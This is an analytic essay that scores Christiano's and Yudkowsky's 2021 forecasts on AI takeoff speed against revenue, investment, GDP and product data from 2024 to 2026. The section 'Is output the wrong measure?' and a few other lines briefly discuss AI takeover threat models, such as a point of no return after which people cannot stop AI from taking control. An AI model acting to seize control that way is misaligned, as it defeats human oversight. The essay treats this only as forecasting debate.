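Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through partners as revenue, while OpenAI's $50 billion leaves out the partners' share, so OpenAI's revenue is closer to Anthropic's than it appears in the table. Other developers also earn money from AI, so total AI revenue is higher than $131 billion.

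Christiano's "few hundred billion" a year is now within reach, about five years after he said it, and without AGI. But that is roughly 0.4% of US output, and he had expected revenue in the trillions before the end. His short-run forecast was also too cautious. In 2023 he guessed that large general models were earning about $1 billion a year and would reach $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner. By the end of 2025 they were earning nearly three times that.

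The combined figures grew at a nearly steady rate. The rate rose a little each year, as Christiano expects before takeoff, but three or four years are too few to establish a trend.

Anthropic's growth was less even. Its annualized revenue was $14 billion in February 2026, $19 billion in March, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in late May, so it more than tripled in about three months. If Anthropic had kept growing at its 2025 rate, ninefold over the year, its annualized revenue would have reached about $22 billion by late May and $56 billion by the end of October. It actually reached $47 billion and $81 billion, which was about four months ahead of trend in May and two months ahead in October. That is a small break by the measure AI Impacts uses, but only because the earlier trend was already so steep.

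Anthropic's revenue growth slowed over the summer. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, gives Anthropic's actual revenue as $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. That is growth of 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the main reason for the slowdown was that rivals' models had improved relative to Anthropic's. Customers disliked several of Anthropic's releases, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them.

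If he is right, part of one company's gain is another's loss, and the total should be smoother than either company's share. Christiano had expected roughly this. He said a new competitor could emerge and progress faster, and that the size of each step would depend on arbitrary decisions about when to release.

### The coding forecast

Christiano's clearest prediction about money concerned coding assistants. In September 2021, shortly after OpenAI showed its code-writing model Codex, he said he expected its value to be modest compared with the cost of research. He suggested that its value might rise quickly to somewhere below $10 million a year and then double every year. OpenAI later retired that model and reused the name for a different product, so the forecast is best applied to coding assistants in general.

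Starting from $10 million in 2021, five doublings give $320 million in 2026. If the quick rise had lasted until 2022, the figure would be $160 million.

Revenue had already passed Christiano's forecast by 2024. Microsoft said that summer that GitHub Copilot, the first widely sold coding assistant, had become a bigger business than all of GitHub, its code-hosting site, had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. GitHub was taking in a few hundred million dollars a year at the time of the purchase, while Christiano's path allowed at most $80 million for 2024. Anthropic began selling its coding agent, Claude Code, to the public in 2025. InterCapital, an investment firm, says Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualized revenue that November and $2.5 billion by February 2026. Its competitor Cursor also passed $1 billion in November. Claude Code's annualized revenue in February was about eight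 times what Christiano's path allowed for all of 2026.

The predicted rate of growth was wrong too. Growing from $10 million in September 2021 to $2.5 billion in February 2026 takes eight doublings in about four and a half years, or roughly a 3.5-fold increase each year. Claude Code grew that much in a few months.

Yudkowsky had offered a bet on this forecast in which Christiano would win if Codex technology developed as described and Yudkowsky would win otherwise. Christiano declined and wanted to bet instead on whether the value would be above or below some figure. He doubted that a product failing to make money would surprise him more than it surprised Yudkowsky, but big jumps in value would surprise him. Yudkowsky wouldn't commit to a direction because he thought Codex might stagnate for five years or spread to most programmers in two.

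On Yudkowsky's terms he would have won, but not by much. Suppose Christiano had given his own path a 40% chance, allowing some margin for error, and Yudkowsky had given it 15%. "Anything else" would then have had a 60% chance on Christiano's view and 85% on Yudkowsky's, so that outcome would favor Yudkowsky by half a bit. A bet on whether revenue would exceed $320 million would have been more informative about the two views, but neither man stated odds on it.

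Yudkowsky also proposed that Christiano should win if income rose along a smooth exponential and that he himself should win if it looked "jumpier," then asked how anyone would quantify that. Claude Code's revenue looks like a jump if we count the product alone, because it went from nothing to $1 billion within six months. The market as a whole grew more continuously. Customers already had Copilot and Cursor, and revenue from all AI coding tools grew several-fold a year from 2024, much like AI revenue in general.

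He also worried that revenue would understate the value of these tools, because competition can hold down prices while the tools keep improving. This has probably happened. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports Anthropic's claim that customers pay 40% less per task with that model than with its predecessor. Christiano forecast value, not sales, so his real error may be larger than a factor of eight.

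### Where the money came from

Yudkowsky said it would be hard to persuade him to bet on which field might see a big jump in income, but that he "sure would bet on" something relatively unregulated, such as Codex or romantic chatbots. He was right about coding. SiliconANGLE (2026) calls Claude Code one of the main contributors to Anthropic's growth. Rijo reports that companies pay less than $75 a month for each employee who uses Claude for work other than coding. At that price, it would take at least 90 million such users to produce $81 billion a year.

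The sources of AI revenue so far count somewhat against Christiano. He had predicted "gradually escalating value of AI in lots of different industries," and in a comment beneath the conversation he said Yudkowsky should be more confident that almost all AI profits would come from areas that had earned nearly as much in recent years. So far much of the money has come from one industry, software, which had earned little from AI a few years earlier.

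Regulation may be part of the reason, as Yudkowsky said, but software also suits AI because programmers can test code as soon as AI writes it and are used to adopting new tools. Still, the number of businesses that pay Anthropic more than $100,000 a year has grown from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900, according to Tully.

### Does speculative spending count as impact?

Investors can put money into AI because they expect it to transform the world, whether or not it does. Christiano said most of the trillions would come in hope of future profit, so a speculative boom still fulfils his forecast about investment. It also supports his argument that no developer can leap ahead, because that argument depends on how many people are searching for improvements, and investors can pay their salaries as easily as customers can.

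It can't fulfil his forecast that AI will have large effects on the world before AGI. For that, AI has to do useful work that somebody pays for. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). But nearly all of this was an accounting charge. The company had issued notes that convert into shares and had to record a loss as the shares became more valuable. Excluding that charge and a few other items, such as staff shares, Tully finds an operating profit of $1.62 billion.

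He also reports that Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing at the end of 2025, and more than two dollars by the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million, though it made a profit if staff shares and charitable gifts are left out. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

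These revenues are real sales, so AI is not merely a speculative asset like the ones Yudkowsky compared it to. But companies have also made commitments that depend on much larger revenue later. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments equal about 11 years of its current revenue. The part due by the end of 2030 averages around $108 billion a year, more than the company now takes in. Anthropic warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). If it does, some of today's investment will have been wasted.

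As a further test, Christiano said he would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than it cost, though a tenfold return wouldn't surprise him in a case chosen for its success. He gave spending $1 billion and then earning $100 billion a year as an example of a crazy result.

Anthropic is one of the successful cases. Mowshowitz calculates that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it has used about $10 billion of outside money to build a business that takes in $81 billion a year. That is close to the limit of what Christiano said he would accept, but the comparison makes the company look more efficient than it was, because it also spent its own revenue on research and built on years of work that others had paid for.

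### How much credit is this worth?

Christiano complained in 2023 that people who expect a sudden takeoff were ignoring evidence from revenue, and he suggested a way to score it. He imagined such a person spreading their probability evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over annual AI revenue before takeoff, from $10 million (something like ten people in a basement) to $10 trillion. Each tenfold rise in revenue without a takeoff rules out a sixth of that range. Reaching $1 billion a year rules out a third of it, which favors the gradual view by a factor of 1.5. Reaching $131 billion rules out 69%, which favors it by a factor of about 3.2, or 1.7 bits.

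Another participant, who expected a fast takeoff, rejected this, saying that his view implied nothing about revenue from systems short of AGI, just as the law of conservation of energy implies nothing about how quickly tritium decays. He thought everyone had always known that such software could earn at least $1 billion, because translation alone is a $60 billion industry. In his view, the controversial claim was that it would earn $100 trillion, which nobody had tested. Christiano answered that anyone who makes a claim about takeoff speed is also claiming that weaker AI won't transform the world first, so some level of revenue must count against them.

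Christiano is right that such a level exists, but $131 billion a year is probably below it for Yudkowsky. In 2021 Yudkowsky mentioned a hundred-billion-dollar industry of AI companions as something the world might see within ten years if AGI hadn't arrived. The 1.7 bits figure is therefore best read as an upper limit, since it relies on a probability distribution that Yudkowsky never adopted.

The investment forecast is better evidence. Christiano said spending and valuations would climb enormously before AGI, and Yudkowsky said his model nearly ruled this out. Spending is still well short of the trillions they were discussing, but the four companies' plans for 2026 were about five times what they spent in 2021, and the rise came without any sudden leap. Christiano's coding forecast, by contrast, was badly wrong about both size and growth rate, but he erred by expecting too little economic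 impact before AGI, and Yudkowsky had not expected more.

The verdict is *favours continuity*, but probably by less than one bit of evidence, because neither man gave odds and Yudkowsky had allowed for heavy investment by the end of the same conversation.

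## Has AI changed economic growth yet?

AI has raised economic growth only a little so far, mostly through spending on data centers in the United States. The world economy is growing by only about 3% in 2026, and there is no clear sign yet of a boost from people using AI. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires growth of about 19% a year for four years. Yudkowsky also expected ordinary growth until very late, so today's figures don't distinguish between their predictions, though they would begin to if AGI arrived within the next few years.

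### World and US growth

Output that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles in *n* years when (1 + *g*)ⁿ = 2, so doubling in eight years requires growth of 9.1% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% in 2025 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). Its economists think the AI boom is offsetting the damage from much higher oil and gas prices.

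The US economy grew about 2.2% over the latest four quarters, below the average of 3.1% since 1947 given in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Growth in the latest quarter alone was faster, at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the quarter before, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But quarterly rates swing widely. A chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth.

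| Growth rate | What it describes | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | US economy, year to the third quarter of 2026 | 32 |
| 3.1% | World economy, 2026 forecast | 23 |
| 4.3% | US economy, third quarter of 2026 alone | 16 |
| 9.1% | Christiano's eight-year doubling | 8 |
| 18.9% | Christiano's four-year doubling | 4 |

A fast takeoff by Christiano's definition would be almost unprecedented. AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for times when output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long, and found one likely case, between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC. This base rate favours Christiano's prediction of a slow takeoff, but only weakly, because output estimates for that period are little more than guesses.

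### How much of US growth comes from data centers?

The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025 without data centers and information-processing technology (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, found that technology investment accounted for about half of US growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

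Knightley's figure does not subtract imports. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country produces, so if a US company buys $100 of chips from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 and US GDP does not change. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate that accounts for imports, by Federal Reserve Board economists Paul Soto, Mason Thieu and Jeffrey Allen. They found that AI-related spending added about 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%. Without the 0.45 points subtracted for net imports of computers and parts, the contribution would have been nearly 1.2 points.

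Even the adjusted estimates don't show how fast the economy would have grown without AI, because the builders, electricity and credit that go into data centers might have gone into something else. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that home building fell at a 3.3% rate in the third quarter as data centers crowded it out, while investment in computers rose at a 37.4% rate.

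Imports matter less to Christiano's test, which concerns world output, because a chip that America imports from Taiwan still counts as Taiwanese output. But the boom is small relative to world output. The four largest US technology companies planned to spend about $250 billion more on buildings and equipment in 2026 than in 2025, which would add about 0.2 percentage points to world growth if all of it were extra production.

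### Productivity and jobs

Building data centers raises output whether or not anybody finds the AI they run useful. If AI helps people produce more, it should eventually raise productivity, or output per hour of work.

US productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The government calculated that figure before it raised its estimate of GDP, so the final one will probably be higher. But productivity often jumps when output does, because employers are slow to add hours. Over the whole year it rose 2.1%, according to the title of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average since the 1940s, though higher than in the 2010s.

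A modest benefit from AI could easily be hidden in these numbers. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 37% of US workers were using generative AI by August 2025. If each of them saved 3% of their working time, the total would be about 1.1% of all hours, or about 0.4% a year over the nearly three years since ChatGPT came out. Quarterly growth varies by ten times as much. New technology can even lower measured productivity at first, while companies spend money reorganizing their work and get little in return.

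Studies from 2025 found different effects of AI on jobs. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours, even in occupations that used them heavily. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used US payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other workers. Both findings could be right, since employers can hire fewer beginners in a few occupations without changing the average much. Both studies predate the AI agents of 2026, which can finish much longer tasks.

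IMF head Kristalina Georgieva said in October 2026 that AI's effect on jobs was "a slow moving tsunami, but a tsunami nonetheless." Kurtenbach quotes her estimate that AI will affect about 40% of jobs worldwide over time, including jobs that AI improves as well as those it eliminates.

### Why ordinary growth doesn't settle the argument

Christiano expected AI to raise economic growth before AGI. Steady growth of 3% would count against this prediction only if AGI were already here or clearly imminent. Otherwise, his view is consistent with many years of ordinary growth before AI raises it.

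Yudkowsky expected growth to stay on trend, and in 2021 he called it "massively overdetermined" that world output would not double over four years before the end of the world. He thought the need for permission would hold AI back in many areas besides vaccines. He argued that opening borders and building houses could make the world much richer but that both are illegal, and he expected governments to forbid AIs from building houses too. He also argued that flawless machine translation would not remove visas or trade barriers.

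Christiano argued that AI deployment would speed up gradually. Current AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be fast, so he expected there to be AI in between that takes an intermediate time. The two sides disagree about whether companies can put that intermediate AI to work across the economy before someone builds AI that can ignore the rules.

Ordinary growth also fits a third view. In April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread only as fast as people and institutions can change. They compared it to electricity, which did little for factories until owners redesigned them around electric motors, decades after the first power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument with Rishi Bommasani in a November 2026 essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities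 to keep improving quickly, and they take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously. But they think human and organizational change will matter more than AI's abilities in determining how soon society feels the effects.

This view resembles Yudkowsky's on growth before AGI but differs on what comes next. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani think the same obstacles will slow even very capable AI, while Yudkowsky thinks such an AI will get around them. Several more years of 3% growth would be consistent with both views.

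The way economists measure output can also understate AI's progress. Imagine an economy that spends equally on two kinds of goods, which people always consume in fixed proportions. If AI makes one kind ten times cheaper and doesn't change the cost of the other, both together cost 55% of what they did, so the same resources buy about 1.8 times as much. If AI instead makes the first kind ten thousand times cheaper, the same resources buy only about twice as much as they did originally. Most of the difference between those two AIs doesn't appear in the growth figures, because the goods AI didn't improve make up most of the remaining cost in both cases.

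### Is output the wrong measure?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has long argued against defining takeoff in terms of economic growth. In his view, the important threshold is the point of no return, after which people can no longer stop AI from taking control. He thinks it could come well before or well after growth accelerates, but will probably come before. If so, the growth figures would still look normal at that point.

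He would rather argue about things that directly affect the outcome, such as whether a smaller disaster will serve as a warning and whether researchers will have powerful AI tools to help with alignment before they need them.

Christiano chose output because he considered it a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military advantage. That relies on his argument that somebody will build and profit from a weaker AI before a stronger one. If regulation or slow adoption blocks the weaker AI's profits but does not stop the stronger AI, output is no longer a good indicator. So Kokotajlo's objection depends on much the same question as Yudkowsky's.

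But his alternative is much harder to check, because people might recognize a point of no return only years later, if at all, whereas statisticians publish figures for economic output every quarter. Christiano's test may measure the wrong thing, but it is one of the few in the debate that could clearly show one side to be wrong.

### What happens if AGI comes soon

Christiano's test depends on which doubling comes first, so it becomes harder to pass the sooner AGI arrives. In an early comment on the debate, Kokotajlo reasoned that if AGI came in 2030, then on Christiano's view the world economy should be doubling in 2029, should have doubled from 2025 through 2028, and should probably have been accelerating by the time of his comment.

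It is now practically impossible for output to double between the end of 2024 and the end of 2028. After growth of 3.5% in 2025 and about 3.1% in 2026, output would have to grow 37% in both 2027 and 2028. A doubling between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030 is still mathematically possible. The table shows how fast output would have to grow if it first grew for some years at 3.4%, the IMF's forecast for 2027.

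| Years at 3.4% first | Growth then needed to double by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 19% a year for four years |
| One | 25% a year for three years |
| Two | 37% a year for two years |
| Three | 81% in one year |

Kokotajlo's group now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. If that is right, and within another year or two AI either doubles world output in a single year or ends the world, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition, because world output would not have doubled over a four-year period first.

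Christiano seems to have accepted this. Kokotajlo recalled him saying that AGI within ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff, and asked him to correct the paraphrase if it was wrong. Because the economy had not accelerated, Christiano mostly became more doubtful that AGI would come so soon, while Kokotajlo mostly became more doubtful that takeoff would be slow.

Christiano and Kokotajlo both gave probabilities that can be scored, which is unusual in this debate. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about 30%, and Kokotajlo gave it 85% when defined by doublings of output. A fast takeoff would favor Kokotajlo by a ratio of 0.85/0.30, or 1.5 bits, and a slow one would favor Christiano by 0.70/0.15, or 2.2 bits. But if Christiano already thought that early AGI would probably bring a fast takeoff, then a fast takeoff by the early 2030s would favor Kokotajlo by less than 0.8 bits on the question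 of takeoff speed. Most of Christiano's error would be about when AGI comes.

Yudkowsky never gave a number, but "massively overdetermined" implies that he thought a slow takeoff very unlikely. Rob Bensinger, his colleague at MIRI, guessed that Yudkowsky would put the probability far below 30%, because a slow takeoff requires several conditions to hold. AI has to become powerful enough to double the economy, people have to allow it to, and building superintelligence has to remain impossible for the four years the doubling takes.

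### Could the four-year doubling still come first?

Even in a slow takeoff, the economy may be growing at only 3% a year a few years before it doubles in a single year. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if AI's share of the economy starts tiny and grows quickly, it will hardly affect total output until just before it dominates. The post concludes that AI could develop gradually and still fail Christiano's test.

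A reply beneath the post argued that it could still pass. Suppose AI can do anything people can, so total output is what people produce plus what AI produces, and AI's output triples every year.

| Year | People | AI | Total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 100 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 100 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

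The economy first doubles within a single year in year 5. Over the four years before that, AI alone almost doubles it, and ordinary growth in human output brings the total to more than double. So this takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, even though growth is only 2% four years before the one-year doubling.

The result depends on AI's output tripling each year. If it multiplies by *k* each year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces 1/(*k* − 2) as much as people do. Total output is then (*k* − 1)/(*k* − 2) times what people produce. When *k* is 3, total output is twice what people produce, so the four-year doubling has just finished. When *k* is 4, total output is 1.5 times what people produce, so the four-year doubling is incomplete and the takeoff is fast. Ordinary growth raises the highest *k* that avoids a fast takeoff from 3 to a little over 3.

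The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is a crude guide to which side of the limit we are on. It is about 0.1% of world output and has grown 3.4 to 4.5 times a year since 2023. If it kept growing 4.5 times a year, the one-year doubling would begin in about four years. Output would have grown only about 1.6 times in the four years before that, which is less than a doubling, so the takeoff would be fast. But revenue is not the same as the value of what AI produces, AI can't yet replace people in most work, and Anthropic's growth has already slowed. If combined revenue growth fell below three times a year, the same calculation would give a slow takeoff.

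Christiano also forecast that an eight-year doubling of output will come before a two-year one, which is a stricter test. In the tripling example, the first two-year doubling begins when AI produces about a seventh as much as people do. Total output is then only about 1.4 times its level eight years earlier, including ordinary growth. The example would pass only if AI's output grew less than about twofold each year. With tripling, it therefore counts as a slow takeoff on the one-year test but a fast one on the two-year test.

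Continuity proponents can also reply, more simply, that the test does not depend on when AGI arrives. If AGI arrived in 2028 but regulation and slow adoption delayed its economic effects, output might double between 2029 and 2032 and then double again within a single year. Christiano's prediction would be correct as worded, but people would not have had the early warning he expected.

### Bets on faster growth

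In 2021 and 2022, Christiano offered Yudkowsky odds on rapid economic growth. He gave a 25% chance that real growth would exceed 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045, and that both of them would attribute it to automation rather than to something like recovery from a pandemic. Yudkowsky would win once it looked like the world would end before four such years could pass. Christiano's example of such a sign was a year of 50% growth right after a year of less than 10%.

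Four years of 10% annual growth raise output by only 46%, so Christiano could win this bet without output coming close to doubling in four years. His odds depend more on when AI transforms the economy than on how smoothly it does so. He said he would give a higher probability without the 2045 deadline, but that removing it would make it even harder for Yudkowsky to win.

A second bet, for money, began in August 2026, when the economist Benjamin Moll proposed betting on explosive growth and the philosopher William MacAskill suggested terms. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen joined MacAskill's side, and Andrew Ho joined Moll's. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the agreed terms. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. Because the comparison is with a previous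 peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics one day count AIs.

MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. That figure is a price rather than anyone's forecast. MacAskill's side presumably thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side that it is lower. The price may also be a little low as a guide to what they believe, because money is worth less to winners who live in a much richer country. (MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI risks.)

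A single year of 15% growth in the United States would fall short of the 19% a year needed to double output in four years, and it would cover only one country. But the US has never grown that fast in peacetime, so it would be strong evidence that AI is transforming the economy. Whether it favoured Christiano would depend on how growth continued afterwards.

If no such year comes by 2033, Moll wins, but the result will be weak evidence on whether Christiano or Yudkowsky is right. Moll's side bet against explosive growth, and Yudkowsky also expects none before AGI. Moll's side would technically have been right even if the world ended in 2031 after a decade of 2% growth.

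### Is the world already alarmed?

Christiano also said that incredibly powerful AI would arrive in a world where "probably everyone is already freaking out." Many Americans do say they are worried. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. A September Quinnipiac poll found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

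Governments have begun to take mild action on AI. In September the White House got AI companies to sign voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in November, and Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details.

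Yudkowsky had predicted that alarm would look something like this, and he compared it to Covid. The world was frightened of the virus, he wrote, but regulators kept to their usual pace and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had doses for themselves. By this comparison, people may be frightened of AI and still do little about it. Christiano had not said how much alarm he expected or what it would lead governments to do, so the polls fit his forecast without ruling out Yudkowsky's.

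The growth question is *not yet resolved*. World output has not doubled within four years, let alone one, and both men's views allowed for growth of about 3% in 2026. If AGI arrives by about 2030 and transforms the economy within a year or two, the evidence will favour discontinuity, unless growth speeds up very soon.

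## How did the forecasts on translation, self-driving cars, chatbots and Nvidia turn out?

Christiano was mostly right about what AI would be able to do and mostly wrong about the business of AI. Machine translation in 2024 was about as good as he expected, and driverless cars were as limited as he thought most likely. But Nvidia's markup, which he expected to shrink, has grown. Yudkowsky rarely offered a competing forecast, so these results are better evidence of Christiano's judgment than of how takeoff will go.

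On 4 November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed what AI would do by 2024. Christiano offered to give a median forecast for any question Yudkowsky asked, but warned that his answers would be easy to beat because he was "not thinking." He expected to lose to specialists in each field, but to beat good general forecasters on machine learning. He based his forecasts on how well something worked and how fast it was improving. That is little help in predicting who will sell a product or at what price, and on those questions he was often guessing.

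### Translation

Yudkowsky asked whether in 2024 he would be able to hire an artist who spoke no English and talk to them almost seamlessly through a machine. Christiano's median forecast was that real-time text translation would be about as good as a fairly skilled bilingual person typing as fast as they could. He thought speech would probably work too, with more delay and at a higher price. He didn't expect ordinary video calls to include it, because building it in would be too much trouble.

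Christiano's translation forecast was close. At the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation, human judges compared specialized systems, online translators and general language models, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in nine of eleven language pairs. The organizers still considered the problem unsolved. Samsung began selling a phone that translated calls in both directions that January, and OpenAI demonstrated spoken translation in May. Christiano was slightly too pessimistic about video calls, since Zoom and Microsoft Teams offered translated captions.

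Christiano did worse on the economics. In his typical scenario, Google was well ahead, most translation was free, translation at that quality cost about $0.01 a word, and total revenue was in the tens of millions of dollars a year. Google kept offering free translation, but its translator was not the best. At 2024 prices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could translate 1,000 words for two or three cents, compared with $10 at the price Christiano predicted. Investors valued DeepL, a German translation company, at $2 billion in May 2024, and outside estimates put its revenue that year well above $100 million.

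These errors came from not knowing the industry. Christiano told Yudkowsky at the time that he didn't know the economics and that checking them would be the first way to improve the forecast. A few weeks later he guessed that machine translation was already worth about $100 million a year and that this would roughly double annually. At that rate it would have been worth about $800 million in 2024, but nobody can check this because most translation is free and its value never appears as revenue.

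Yudkowsky based his forecast on the view that GPT-3 must understand text well enough for the same knowledge to support very good translation, if somebody found out how to use it. He guessed that perhaps 300 programmers worked on translation worldwide, most of them making tiny improvements to existing methods because the field wasn't exciting. He was right that very good translation was within reach of language models. But he also said that people could go on failing to notice this indefinitely, so stagnation in translation would have fit his view just as well.

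Christiano expected the same technology to succeed. He thought developers could build a "boring" translator by training a big language model and then taking some translation-specific steps, several of which they could skip. Both men also expected the product to make little money, Christiano because Google would give it away and Yudkowsky because translation would be either fiercely competitive or free.

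Christiano and Yudkowsky differed only on who would build it, with Christiano putting somewhat more weight on Google. Christiano asked why Yudkowsky would give a new idea a 50% chance of crushing the established leaders in the final approach to AGI, but less than a 10% chance of doing so in translation. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this was where they disagreed. In the end, a company with no translation product beat the specialists, which fits Yudkowsky's view, but it used the most heavily funded method in AI, which fits Christiano's.

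### Self-driving cars

Christiano gave Tesla a one-third chance of having full self-driving in 2024. If it did, he gave a two-thirds chance that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, would also be operating in a lot of cities. If it didn't, he gave a 10% chance that Waymo would cover about half of big US cities. He said he didn't know whether the numbers made sense. Together, these numbers imply the following odds.

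| Tesla in 2024 | Waymo in 2024 | Christiano's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Full self-driving | In a lot of cities | 22% |
| Full self-driving | Not in a lot of cities | 11% |
| No full self-driving | In about half of big US cities | 7% |
| No full self-driving | In fewer | 60% |

The forecast in the last row came true. Tesla sold a system called Full Self-Driving in 2024, but the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over. Waymo's driverless taxis were open to the public in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Yudkowsky had asked whether Waymo beating Tesla to driverless taxis would make Tesla's shares crash, but Tesla's value rose from a little over $1 trillion when he asked to about $1.3 trillion at the end of 2024.

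Christiano thought this outcome was the most likely, but a one-third chance for Tesla now looks high. Yudkowsky would have gained a little over half a bit if he had given the actual outcome 90%, but he only asked the questions and gave no probabilities.

Christiano forecast that self-driving cars would be in wide use before AGI, and Yudkowsky forecast that regulators might still be holding them back. Both forecasts are unresolved. Waymo's rides grew from about 700,000 in 2023 to 4 million in 2024 and 14 million in 2025, but at the end of 2025 it served the public in only five metropolitan areas. Regulators were not the main obstacle. California let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023, and Tesla was held back because its system still needed a human driver. This counts a little against Yudkowsky's explanation, though the delay fits his forecast better than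 Christiano's.

### Companion chatbots

In the comments beneath their September conversation, Yudkowsky said his "sheer impression" was that romantic chatbots would earn $1 billion a year before cars could drive themselves anywhere. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if the Chinese industry had already passed that mark. His prediction followed from his general view that lightly regulated products would take off first, but he was guessing at the size of the existing market.

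Revenue has been much smaller than he imagined. Appfigures, which tracks app stores, estimated in August 2025 that companion apps would take in a little over $120 million that year. MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the popular companion app Talkie, had revenue of about $30 million from all its products in 2024, so the Chinese industry probably wasn't earning $1 billion in 2021. The Appfigures estimate excludes sales through websites and people who use a general assistant such as ChatGPT for company. Even so, companion app revenue would have needed to grow about eightfold in 2026 to reach $1 billion.

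Yudkowsky's forecast was about which would come first, and cars that drive anywhere hadn't arrived by the end of 2025 either. Christiano had asked what he meant by such cars, and suggested measuring the revenue of driverless taxis or trucks instead. Yudkowsky worried that this test would be too easy to meet, because existing technology could earn $10 billion a year if people built new cities around it. They never agreed on a definition.

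Christiano said he would be happy to disagree about romantic chatbots but would have to look into them first. He guessed that the technology would change before social habits did, which would slow the chatbots' spread. That seems right so far, since chatbots have become far more capable and most people still don't pay for a companion. Coding tools, Yudkowsky's other candidate for a sudden leap in income, did much better.

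### Nvidia's markup

In a September 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that Nvidia sold its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers use to train AI, for ten times what they cost to make, because that was the size of its lead. He didn't think the lead would last. Until then few people had bought GPUs for anything but games, so rivals had little to gain by catching up, and Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, were already about as good. As AI spending grew, he expected competition to reduce the markup and make computing cheaper.

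Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product, is a rough test of this. If the margin is *m*, the company sells its product for 1/(1 − *m*) times what it costs to make, so selling at ten times cost means a margin of 90%. The last two rows use Nvidia's results for the quarter that ended in October 2026.

| Quarter ending | Gross margin | Price as a multiple of cost |
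|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 65.2% | 2.9 |
| July 2022 | 43.5% | 1.8 |
| October 2025 | 73.4% | 3.8 |
| October 2026 | 74.8% | 4.0 |

The dip in 2022 came from a collapse in demand for gaming chips. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), Nvidia expects a margin of 71–72% in the current quarter. That would still be well above the 2021 level.

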